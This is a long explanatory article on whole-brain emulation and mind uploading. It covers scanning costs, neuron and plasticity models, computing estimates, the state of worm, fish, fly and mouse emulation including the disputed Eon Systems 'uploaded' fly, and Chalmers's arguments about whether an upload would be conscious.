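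Faster optics could reduce the scanning time considerably. ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times LICONN's rate, and costs $175,000 to $250,000, but its resolution is currently much too coarse to trace every neuron. Nobody has built a microscope that combines ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution. One such microscope would take about 16,000 years to scan a human brain, so 16,000 of them could do it in a year. At ExA-SPIM's price, they would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion, excluding staff, chemicals and data processing.

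| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 to 600,000 | Today's fastest machines, running continuously |
| LICONN as demonstrated | About 890,000 | One round of imaging on a standard microscope |
| LICONN with ExA-SPIM's speed | About 16,000 | Optics that nobody has yet built |

Expansion also makes the brain much harder to handle. Expanding it 16-fold in each direction increases its volume about 4,000 times, so 1.2 litres of brain becomes nearly five cubic metres of wet gel. Technicians would have to process it in pieces, keep the expansion even, and match fibres across every cut. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no one has tried the method at close to this scale, and that distortion and differences between batches remain unsolved problems.

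### What each microscope misses

Electron microscope images don't reliably show which receptors are at a synapse or which ion channels are in a neuron's membrane, and both affect how the cell behaves. Gap junctions, where two neurons touch and pass electrical current directly, are also hard to find in these images.

Expansion microscopy can show some of this chemistry, because technicians can attach glowing labels to chosen proteins. LICONN's labels distinguished synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it, and revealed gap junctions between supporting cells. But labels show only the proteins researchers choose to look for, and a brain contains thousands. Researchers have labelled more than 20 in one mouse sample through repeated rounds of staining. Each round adds imaging time, so recording 20 proteins across a human brain could take several times as much work.

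It is important to know what to look for before starting a scan, because electron microscopy usually consumes the tissue slice by slice and expansion microscopy permanently changes it. If researchers later found that an unlabelled protein was essential, they might be unable to go back for it, and the person's brain would be gone.

### Turning images into a wiring diagram

The software that traces neurons through the images sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins two together, and people have to find and fix these errors. In the largest human sample, about one cubic millimetre of cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the original release contained only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for about 150 million people. This is probably an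 underestimate, because many neurons in the sample had fibres that extended beyond its edges.

Better software is reducing the need for human proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an AI system called PATHFINDER, which let people proofread 84 times faster, according to a 2025 preprint by its developers. If it did as well on a whole human brain, proofreading would still occupy nearly two million people for a year, so the software would have to improve much further.

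Another approach gives each neuron its own molecular barcode. Researchers use viruses to make neurons produce random combinations of proteins, so software can match two pieces of the same cell even if the tissue between them is missing. In one test on mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. Only living neurons can make the proteins, so the barcodes can't be added to a brain that has already been preserved. A person who wanted them would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death. The best method of delivery through the bloodstream that the report mentions reaches 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

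Storing the images looks more manageable. At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, a human brain would produce about 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes. One estimate put the world's total digital storage at about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Existing software can compress electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes. To finish a scan in a year, the microscopes would have to output about 600 terabits a second. Detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, already generate raw data faster than that.

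### How a neuron responds

A finished wiring diagram would give the team the network's layout but not the functional rules. The best understood of these govern a neuron's response over a few milliseconds. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest, a neuron's voltage u changes according to

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

Here I(t) is the incoming current, R is the membrane's electrical resistance, u_rest is the voltage the cell returns to when left alone, and τ sets how quickly it returns. Incoming signals push the voltage up while it leaks back towards rest. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse, called a spike, and the voltage resets.

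Simple neuron models are quick to compute but leave out the mechanism that produces the spike. The 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates the separate flows of sodium and potassium through the membrane and can reproduce the spike's shape. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments, because a branch far from the cell body may process its own inputs before passing on the result. Some models use thousands of compartments, although two to five may be enough for many purposes.

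Each of these models contains numbers that a wiring diagram doesn't supply. Some might be read from the tissue. In 2021, Holler and colleagues compared electrical recordings with electron microscope images of the same mouse synapses and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Other numbers are harder to recover because different combinations of ion channels can produce nearly the same firing pattern, so two models might match every available recording and still respond differently to a new input.

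### How a neuron changes

A person's brain also changes as they use it. When a synapse is active several times in quick succession, it can become stronger or weaker for a few seconds. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes or hours, and neurons form new synapses and remove old ones over days and weeks. Most neuroscientists think the brain stores new long-term memories through these slower changes.

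An upload with frozen synapses could not form lasting memories. It could hold information briefly in its ongoing activity, much as someone keeps a phone number in mind by repeating it, but once that activity died away, the network would be the same as before. If everything else worked, the upload might recognise an old friend and follow a conversation, but it wouldn't remember the visit the next day.

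Modellers have rules for how synapses change over the long term. Under one of the best known, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. But simple versions of this rule fail to predict what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. Researchers worked out many of these rules by stimulating cells in a laboratory, and nobody knows whether the rules hold over years of ordinary life.

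A destructive scan can't show how synapses change as a person learns, because it records each synapse only once. A large synapse might have grown that morning or stayed the same size for 30 years. To work out the rule for how a synapse changes, a researcher would need to know its earlier state, the signals it received and its later state. Scientists can grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them in the same way and preserve them at different times to estimate how they change on average. But a neuron in a dish lacks the hormones, sleep and normal inputs of a neuron in a person, all of which may affect how it learns.

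Small errors in these learning rules could matter more than small errors elsewhere. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that a model can tolerate errors smaller than the brain's own noise. This argument works well for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but a slightly wrong learning rule shifts synapses in the same direction every time. If a model strengthened its synapses by an extra 0.1 percent each day and nothing corrected it, they would be 44 percent too strong after a year. Real brains have processes that pull synapses back towards a normal range, but modellers would have to reproduce those correctly too.

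The effects of drugs suggest what might go wrong. Benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, can stop people forming memories while leaving their older memories and most of their wiring intact. Antidepressants can change how a person responds to emotional events. An upload with faulty rules might therefore begin as a recognisable person and slowly become more anxious or less able to learn. People also change with age, illness and medication, so some drift might be acceptable. But the team might need to run the upload for years to discover the drift, and the original person would no longer be there for comparison.

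### Finding out which details matter

The brain depends on more than neurons. Glial cells support neurons and may influence their signals. Neuropeptides are small signalling molecules that spread beyond individual synapses and can act over minutes or longer. Researchers have identified between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain. Hormones and other chemicals from the body also affect mood and attention. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open which of these a faithful model needs.

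They also describe a disagreement about how closely an upload's simulated body must match the original. People adjust their movements to the length and weight of their limbs, and the body's chemistry constantly affects the brain, so an upload in a generic body might lose skills or feel different. But people lose limbs, receive donated organs and use artificial cochleas without losing their memories or identity. This suggests a reasonably good simulated body might be enough if the upload could adapt to it, which again requires plasticity.

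Experiments on very small brains could settle some of these questions. Researchers would record and stimulate an animal's neurons, then scan the same brain with molecular labels. They could build one model with a given detail, such as neuropeptides, and another without it. If the simpler model predicted new recordings just as well, the detail would probably be unnecessary for the behaviour tested.

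This approach is practical in tiny animals partly because few pairs of neurons connect directly. In the fruit fly brain, only about 0.01 percent of possible pairs do, so a wiring diagram could reduce the number of pairs researchers need to test by a factor of about 10,000. The State of Brain Emulation Report estimates that emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

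The same experiments are impossible in a whole human brain, where surgeons have recorded only about 100 neurons at once with a single modern probe. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then using that relationship to fill in the missing rules for larger brains. This might work well for features that humans share with other animals. It is riskier for features peculiar to humans, though researchers can test individual human cells in tissue that surgeons have removed. Another limitation of animal experiments is that a fly or fish can't report whether its personality has changed.

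### Why not scan a living brain?

A harmless scan of a living person would avoid many of these problems. Doctors could repeat it to watch synapses change, compare the upload with the original, and scan again if they had missed something. No known method is close to doing this, and the obstacles are mostly physical.

Light scatters in tissue, so light microscopes can see individual cells only about 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the surface of a mouse's brain, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. The most common ways of making neurons light up when they fire also involve altering their genes. Electron beams can't pass through a thick, wet, living organ.

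Magnetic resonance imaging can scan the whole brain without harming it, but the finest whole-brain images of activity that Zanichelli and colleagues report have voxels 0.56 millimetres across. Each could hold about 180 trillion voxels 10 nanometres across. Smaller voxels contain fewer atoms to produce a signal, so noise eventually drowns it out. X-rays can pass through the skull and could in theory resolve much finer detail, but the dose needed to see synapses would damage living cells.

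The remaining option is to place sensors inside the brain. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, while the brain has 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion synapses. Microscopic machines near every synapse might someday do better, and Moravec's and Kurzweil's proposals assume something like this. If the machines processed their own measurements and reduced the result to three petabytes, they could transmit it over a year at about 760 megabits a second. Powering and placing trillions of devices without harming the tissue would probably be harder than getting the data out, and the brain would keep changing throughout the year. Unlike scan-and-copy, gradual replacement depends on solving these problems.

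### The size of the computer

The computing power an upload needs depends on which biological details turn out to matter. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second.

Zanichelli and colleagues examined two models towards the lower end. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one gives each neuron five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and includes synaptic changes lasting a few seconds. For a mouse, they estimate 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At the same rates, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need roughly 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory.

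Neither model includes long-term plasticity, so neither could form new memories. The same report lists full plasticity, including the growth and loss of connections, among the requirements for a minimal brain emulation. These figures are therefore estimates for models that fall short of an upload.

The operation counts also seem to leave out most of the work of updating synapses. An informal memo posted to an online forum in 2026, partly written with AI, adds this work using data published alongside the report. It assumes 170 trillion synapses, each needing about eight operations 10,000 times a second, and arrives at 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second for the detailed model. Although the memo has had no formal review and wrongly treats the projected mouse scan as completed, its calculations are explicit enough to check.

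The memo measures computing power in Nvidia H100s, processors that AI companies use in large numbers. One H100 can perform about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind a brain model needs, so the arithmetic alone would take about 210,000 of them. Reading the data would take nine million. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the computer reads all of them 10,000 times a second, it must move 27 exabytes every second, and an H100 reads about three terabytes a second from its memory. The processors would be idle most of the time while data loaded.

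Because neurons are usually quiet, a better program would leave a synapse alone until a spike arrived, then calculate in one step how the synapse had changed since the last spike. If neurons fire about once a second on average, this removes nearly all the reading. The main limit is then the number of processors needed to hold the synapses in memory.

Storing 170 trillion synapses at 16 bytes each would take 2.7 petabytes, close to the report's upper figure. The memo doubles this to about five petabytes to include long-term plasticity, then reduces it to 3.5 by assuming that some numbers are stored less precisely. An H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes, so 3.5 petabytes would fill about 40,000 of them, which the memo prices at $2 an hour each. The memo's lower estimates also assume that engineers can delete the weakest synapses.

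| Treatment of weak synapses | Memory | H100 processors | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them | 3.5 petabytes | About 40,000 | About $80,000 |
| Delete some | 2 petabytes | About 20,000 | About $40,000 |
| Delete most | 1 petabyte | About 10,000 | About $20,000 |

The central figure of $40,000 an hour therefore depends on discarding part of the person's connectome. Nobody has shown that this is safe in a detailed brain model, and some of those weak synapses might hold memories. The rounding is also generous, since two petabytes would fill 25,000 processors. If the plasticity data needed full precision, keeping every synapse would take about 56,000 processors.

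The memo's estimate may also assume too high a reading speed. Spikes arrive at scattered places in memory, which, according to the memo, might slow processors to only 10 to 30 percent of their normal reading rate. At one spike per neuron per second and 64 bytes per update, running the brain would then take 12,000 to 36,000 processors. Zanichelli and colleagues give typical human firing rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, and the top of that range would require four times as many processors. Newer processors hold more data, up to 288 gigabytes in one the report mentions, so fewer would be needed, though each would probably cost more to rent.

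Communication sets another limit. The processors have to exchange spikes, and at 10,000 steps a second they have only a tenth of a millisecond to finish each step. Running the upload at ten times human speed would leave a hundredth of a millisecond. Adding processors gives each one less to calculate but creates more connections between them. Over recent decades, processing power has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory and 1.4-fold for the links between chips, so memory and links have fallen further behind.

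In the largest practical test so far, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 processors, with connections estimated from brain scans of much lower resolution. Their model had 47.8 trillion synapses, fewer than a third of the number the memo assumes, and ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. If engineers reached normal speed at the memo's central price, running one upload continuously would cost about $350 million a year.

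## How far has brain emulation come?

Nobody has emulated any animal's brain by the standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set in 2025, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". Such a model would use a complete and verified connectome, cover neurons throughout the body, distinguish many types of cell, divide each neuron into compartments and have full plasticity. It would include neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. It would also run in time steps short enough to capture events inside a cell, which can take microseconds or less.

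A model that met the standard would only be a candidate emulation, because researchers would still have to check how closely it matched the animal. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion to the 2025 report, Schons sets a similar standard but accepts millisecond time steps and asks for a virtual body.

Modellers need a wiring map to build the network, and recordings from living neurons to adjust and test it. The recording figures below are Schons's estimates of the share of each nervous system covered by the largest recordings that can distinguish single cells.

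| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All of it, in several animals | About 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | About 1% |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | About 2% |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% | Almost none |

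The fly brain's wiring is better mapped than the zebrafish larva's, but its activity is harder to record. Air-filled breathing tubes run through the fly's brain and scatter light, so microscopes struggle to pick out individual cells at work. The zebrafish larva is transparent, but researchers are still correcting its wiring map.

### The worm

Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but no convincing digital worm has followed, partly because the diagram leaves out much of the signalling. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and no model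 of it yet includes them.

The 1986 map combined parts of five worms, and later maps suggest that as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A model built from the combined map would not be an upload of any particular worm.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, is among the most detailed attempts. It models 136 neurons, each with many compartments, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The team matched five neurons to electrical recordings from real cells and estimated the rest from neurons with similar roles. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from live worms. In a virtual fluid, the model zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a worm does, and its movement changes what it senses next. Deleting its synapses stops it from moving forward properly.

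That test suggests the connections matter to the model's behaviour, but the model includes only 136 neurons, 45 percent of the worm's total, and performs only one behaviour. The team also chose the synaptic strengths to reproduce recorded activity, so that match is weak evidence that a real worm's synapses have those strengths.

Other researchers ignore the wiring and train software to predict a worm's future neural activity from its past activity. This approach can at best produce a simulation, not an emulation. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Based on how quickly their results improved with more data, they estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

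### The zebrafish

Researchers on the ZAPBench project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva for two hours. They held its head still, showed it moving patterns and flashes of light, and detected its attempts to swim. They also imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Once people have corrected the tracing of neurons in these images, modellers will be able to build a network from the fish's wiring and check it against its recorded activity. But the recordings captured only about one reading a second, roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons.

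Existing zebrafish models cover particular circuits or behaviours. Vishwanathan and colleagues modelled about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem, using their traced connections. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, although the wiring came from one fish and the recordings from 20 others. Another model, simZFish, has a network based on recordings and behaviour rather than a connectome. It reproduces the reflex that keeps a larva in place in a current, and its builders used it to control a swimming robot.

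An uploading team could not record most of a person's neurons, so it would depend on learning general rules from some brains and applying them to others. One early result is less encouraging. When Immer and colleagues trained software on two other fish before training it on the ZAPBench fish, its predictions did not improve. This is a single negative result on a new test, so it doesn't settle whether this approach can work.

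### What the fly's wiring can predict

The best evidence that a connectome can reveal how a brain works comes from a fruit fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They took the wiring of an adult female's brain, with more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses, and gave every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j was

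w_ij = W × s_i × n_ij

Here n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron i to neuron j. The sign s_i is +1 if neuron i excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. Other researchers had predicted these signs from the appearance of each neuron's synapses. W has one value for the whole brain and was the only number the team had to fit. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

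The team then activated different taste neurons in the model and noted which other neurons responded. They compared the results with recordings from real flies, and silenced or activated the corresponding neurons to see whether the flies' behaviour changed as predicted. They did the same for the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. The model was right in 91 percent of 164 tests. It also predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, and experiments supported this.

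This was an impressive result for a model with one adjustable number, and the grooming tests are especially useful because the team had set that number using the feeding circuit. But most of the tests concerned two circuits that neuroscientists already understood well, so the 91 percent score does not mean that the model reproduces 91 percent of a fly's behavior.

| Requirement for a minimal emulation | The 2024 fly model |
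|---|---|
| Complete connectome | Chemical synapses in the brain, but no gap junctions |
| Neurons throughout the body | About 91% of the brain's neurons, none in the nerve cord |
| Many cell types | Neurons either excite or inhibit |
| Full plasticity | None |
| Neurons with compartments | Each neuron is a single point |
| Interacting neuromodulators | Dopamine and serotonin act as ordinary excitatory signals |
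| Steps fast enough for events inside cells | Suited to spikes, not to finer processes |

The model's neurons are silent until someone activates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The team tested the model's predictions on other flies, so the predictions that succeeded show that the model captured wiring that flies share. Even genetically identical flies can have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left. These tests could not show whether the model had kept any habits of the fly whose brain it came from.

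### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating, beside an animation of brain activity. A couple of days later Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, had worked on the fly.

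Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the team built the fly from earlier work, joining Shiu's brain model to a model of the fly's visual system and a virtual body called NeuroMechFly. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, software activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. After the brain model ran for 15 milliseconds, the software read a small selection of the neurons that carry commands from the brain, used them to direct the body for another 15 milliseconds, and updated what the fly sensed.

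The connectome model helped to select the behaviour. One type of neuron set the walking speed, two others steered, and others started grooming or feeding, but the model did not coordinate the six legs. A real fly coordinates its legs with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, and Eon's model had none of them. Eon instead used slightly modified versions of NeuroMechFly's existing walking controllers, which had learned by imitating real flies. The team also chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. The visual activity on the screen had little effect on what the simulated fly did, and Eon called it somewhat "decorative".

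NeuroMechFly could already do much of this without Eon's brain model. EPFL, the Swiss university where Pavan Ramdya's group built it, describes a virtual fly that navigates while reacting to sights, smells and obstacles. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an online critique, argues that the video would have looked much the same if the connectome had been replaced by a short script that made the fly groom when there was dust, feed when there was sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

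The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance and gait can hide a brain model's mistakes, because it can turn even a badly timed signal into a convincing step. The foundation would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. It would also look for the activity that serves as a fly's internal compass, and for an individual fly's memories.

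Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. As The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported, her team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body through a trainable network, which they rewarded for producing realistic walking. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. An *eLife* assessment described the main purpose of the resulting paper, *The digital sphinx*, as countering Eon's "grandiose claims".

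The worm experiment may not match Eon's method exactly. The Transmitter reported that Eon also used reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding success, to connect the parts, but Eon's own account mentions hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. A trained network can learn to use almost any signal, so it can compensate for a bad brain model more easily than a few fixed links can. But in both cases, realistic walking reveals little about the brain model, because other software produces the steps.

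Eon could test what the connectome contributes by randomly shuffling its connections and rerunning the virtual fly. If the fly still stopped to groom and found the food, the real wiring would not have been necessary. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at Janelia, told The Transmitter that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model did better than a random network. The 91 percent figure doesn't show this either. It appears to be the score from 2024, when Shiu's model had no body, and Eon's technical account gives no separate score for the virtual fly.

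The company conceded much of this. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was not "a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg had acknowledged in his announcement that the fly could not form long-term memories and that nobody had scanned its body. He later told The Verge that uploading has levels and is not "a binary concept". According to the online critique's response, this definition made Shiu's 2024 model, and any other model that used a connectome, a partial upload already.

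Some of Eon's advisers objected too. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Ken Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. The economist Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted his comment. The dispute doesn't weaken the 2024 results, which Shiu's team had checked against real flies, but Eon's video adds very little to them.

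Eon used a map of the brain alone, but a fuller one already existed. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in September 2025 that researchers had released a complete wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the diagram's publication in *Cell*. It covers about 166,000 neurons, including some 33,000 in the cord. Modellers can now trace a command from the brain into the circuits that control the legs, instead of passing it directly to a ready-made controller. They would still have to find the functional rules for those circuits and model the muscles.

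### Mice, and the limits of larger computers

The best-studied piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the animal was alive, then mapped its wiring. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected synapses, but by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 of the axons in the map.

Models of the mouse brain have mostly relied on statistics for their wiring. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues modelled about 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex in detail, surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones, and adjusted the connections to match recordings. Independent experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about how the cortex is connected. A later study found that the model's electrical currents did not match real recordings, and the researchers had to adjust its connections and add feedback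 from elsewhere in the brain.

The Blue Brain Project took a similar approach with rats on a much larger scale. It began in 2005, before anyone had large maps of mammalian wiring. Its researchers placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of cortex and connected those whose branches came close together. They then removed connections until the density of synapses matched measurements from real tissue. Their largest recent model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It reproduced some patterns of activity seen in living animals and the results of several laboratory experiments.

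The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the wiring in Blue Brain's model was realistic only statistically. Two rats that had learned different mazes could have the same average number of connections between each type of cell, and Blue Brain's method could not distinguish between them. A match with recorded activity also could not show that the model worked as the brain does, because different combinations of neuron and synapse settings can produce the same activity.

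Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, but writes that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with a budget of about €1 billion over a decade. Blue Brain's lesson for uploading is that a faster computer can run a model with more neurons but can't supply missing information about how a particular brain is connected.

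The same problem affects Lu and colleagues' model, which has as many neurons as a human brain, though in simplified form. At its slowest it ran at about 1/120 of normal speed, so simulating one day would take four months. Faster links between the processors would speed it up, but the model still would not be anyone's upload, because it lacks the detailed wiring in which most neuroscientists think a person's memories lie. Its connections are based on coarse brain scans, which can indicate how strongly two regions are linked but not which neuron connects to which.

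### When might emulation arrive?

In its stated mission, Eon treats brain emulation as "an engineering sprint, not a decades-long research program". According to the online critique of its fly, much of the fly neuroscience community had thought even an uploaded fly was probably decades away. By the same account, researchers will probably need years more to measure how each of the fly's thousands of cell types responds to its inputs, then build models and correct them when they fail.

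Forecasts for emulating mammal brains depend heavily on whether researchers must record activity from most of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data captured per second in neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. The largest mouse recordings follow about a million neurons at two readings a second. Following all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain at 200 readings a second would take a 7,000-fold improvement, which researchers would reach in the late 2050s if the trend continued.

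Schons is more pessimistic. He thinks reliable whole-brain recording may come soon for small insects, but for mice perhaps not until late this century, "if at all". A simple extrapolation ignores that brain tissue scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues say no easily foreseeable technology would record every neuron in a mouse, except perhaps "neural dust", a speculative network of tiny implanted sensors. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain.

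Human emulation may therefore depend less on better recordings than on learning to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry. The first good test in a vertebrate could come soon, because in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected a map of the ZAPBench fish's wiring to be available within one to two years. If models built from that map can predict the fish's recorded activity, researchers will have a reason to try the method on mice. If not, they will need to find out which missing details matter before a human brain scan could be enough to build an upload.

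## Would an uploaded mind be conscious?

Philosophers call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. A person with a headache is conscious in this sense, and a thermostat presumably is not. A working upload would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because it copies the brain processes that lead a person to say so.

Examining the inside of an upload would not settle whether it is conscious. Neuroscientists can identify patterns of brain activity that accompany experience in people, but a good emulation would reproduce those patterns too. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, says that nobody has a "consciousness meter". Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, says that no current theory is complete enough to justify trusting any measurement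 of consciousness, and that what works for human brains might fail for machines.

Anyone who hopes to survive by uploading needs to know whether the upload would be conscious. Chalmers writes that if all that remained of a person was an upload without consciousness, then arguably the person would not exist at all. No test for consciousness in an upload is available, so the dispute has to proceed by argument.

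### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument for conscious uploads develops Moravec's story of gradual replacement to answer the worry that the patient's experience might fade unnoticed. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to show that such fading is very unlikely. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.)

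Chalmers starts by defining a system's functional organisation. This consists of the system's components, the states each can be in, the rules by which each component's next state depends on the other components and on outside inputs, and how the system produces its outputs. It does not include what the components are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation in enough detail to fix all their behavioural dispositions, and are in corresponding states. Chalmers defends the principle that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has the same kind of experience.

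To defend this claim, Chalmers assumes the opposite and examines what follows. He supposes that a robot has the same functional organization as he does, but has silicon chips in place of neurons and experiences nothing. He then imagines a row of beings between himself and the robot. In the first, a chip has replaced one neuron, with converters that turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. The next has two chips, and so on until no neurons remain. Every being in the row behaves exactly as Chalmers would, but if the robot experiences nothing, consciousness must disappear somewhere along the row.

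Chalmers finds it hard to believe that swapping a single neuron could switch off a rich field of conscious experience all at once, because no known fundamental law of nature jumps in that way and any particular cut-off would be arbitrary.

If gradually replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips that do the same job produced a robot without consciousness, experience would have to either vanish suddenly along the way or fade. To test the second possibility, David Chalmers imagines Joe, a being halfway between the person and the robot, watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about his throbbing head, but he sees a tepid pink and feels only the mildest twinge. He isn't lying, and he reasons as well as Chalmers does, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out. Chalmers thinks it much more likely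 that experience would not fade at all, in which case the robot would be conscious.

This leaves open whether the robot's experience is like a human's. It might see blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule that out, he picks two beings in the row who differ in no more than a tenth of the brain but whose experiences differ noticeably. A surgeon installs the silicon version of the differing part beside the living tissue, with a switch to choose between them. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience of an apple from red to blue, and flipping it back reverses the change, but the person notices nothing. The organisation is the same in both positions, so the switch could not cause surprise or a new belief. Chalmers calls these "dancing qualia" and finds them even harder to accept than fading ones.

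Both thought experiments depend on the premise that a conscious being who is rational and paying attention cannot be badly wrong about its own experience. Chalmers generalises this premise from familiar cases and calls the result a plausibility argument, not a proof.

### Could Joe be wrong about his own experience?

John Searle, a philosopher who rejected the idea that running a program is enough for a mind, imagined the replacement differently. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, the patient realises that he is going blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice report a red object. He understands what is happening to him but can't control what he says. Chalmers replies that the patient's panic and new beliefs would have to correspond to some change in how the brain works, and the thought experiment allows no such change.

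A better objection is that some people with brain damage are blind but sincerely insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that damage has impaired the way these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe's mind works normally. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports the philosopher Ned Block's reply that Joe's introspection is malfunctioning if it gives the wrong answer about everything. Chalmers can call it healthy only by assuming that health depends on functional organisation alone, which begs the question. Block's reply weakens Chalmers's argument considerably, because all the evidence that people judge their experiences well comes from people with ordinary brains.

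Mogensen also offers a way for consciousness to disappear without vanishing suddenly or fading. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity that spans a whole brain and can occur only in a brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether what produces it is still a brain. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. It remains a statue of Aristotle, but at some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue. Similarly, there would be no fact about whether Joe had the original vivid experience or none, which is different from having a dim experience.

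This reply requires that consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. It also requires that no part of the brain-wide pattern can produce experience by itself. Otherwise, a surgeon who replaced only the neurons that handle vision might create a person who heard normally but saw nothing and never noticed the loss. Mogensen shows that someone can consistently deny that the robot is conscious, but not that the denial is true.

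The switch experiment has also lost some support. In 1995 Chalmers considered it the more powerful of his two arguments, but Mogensen notes that Chalmers now prefers the fading argument. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, contend that the switch argument equivocates.

### From silicon neurons to software

Even if the premise is true, the argument supports only the conclusion that an upload is conscious if it is a functional isomorph of a conscious brain. It doesn't show that anyone can build such an isomorph. Chalmers says that if neurons do something no chip can do, no silicon isomorph could exist and his principle would not apply to silicon.

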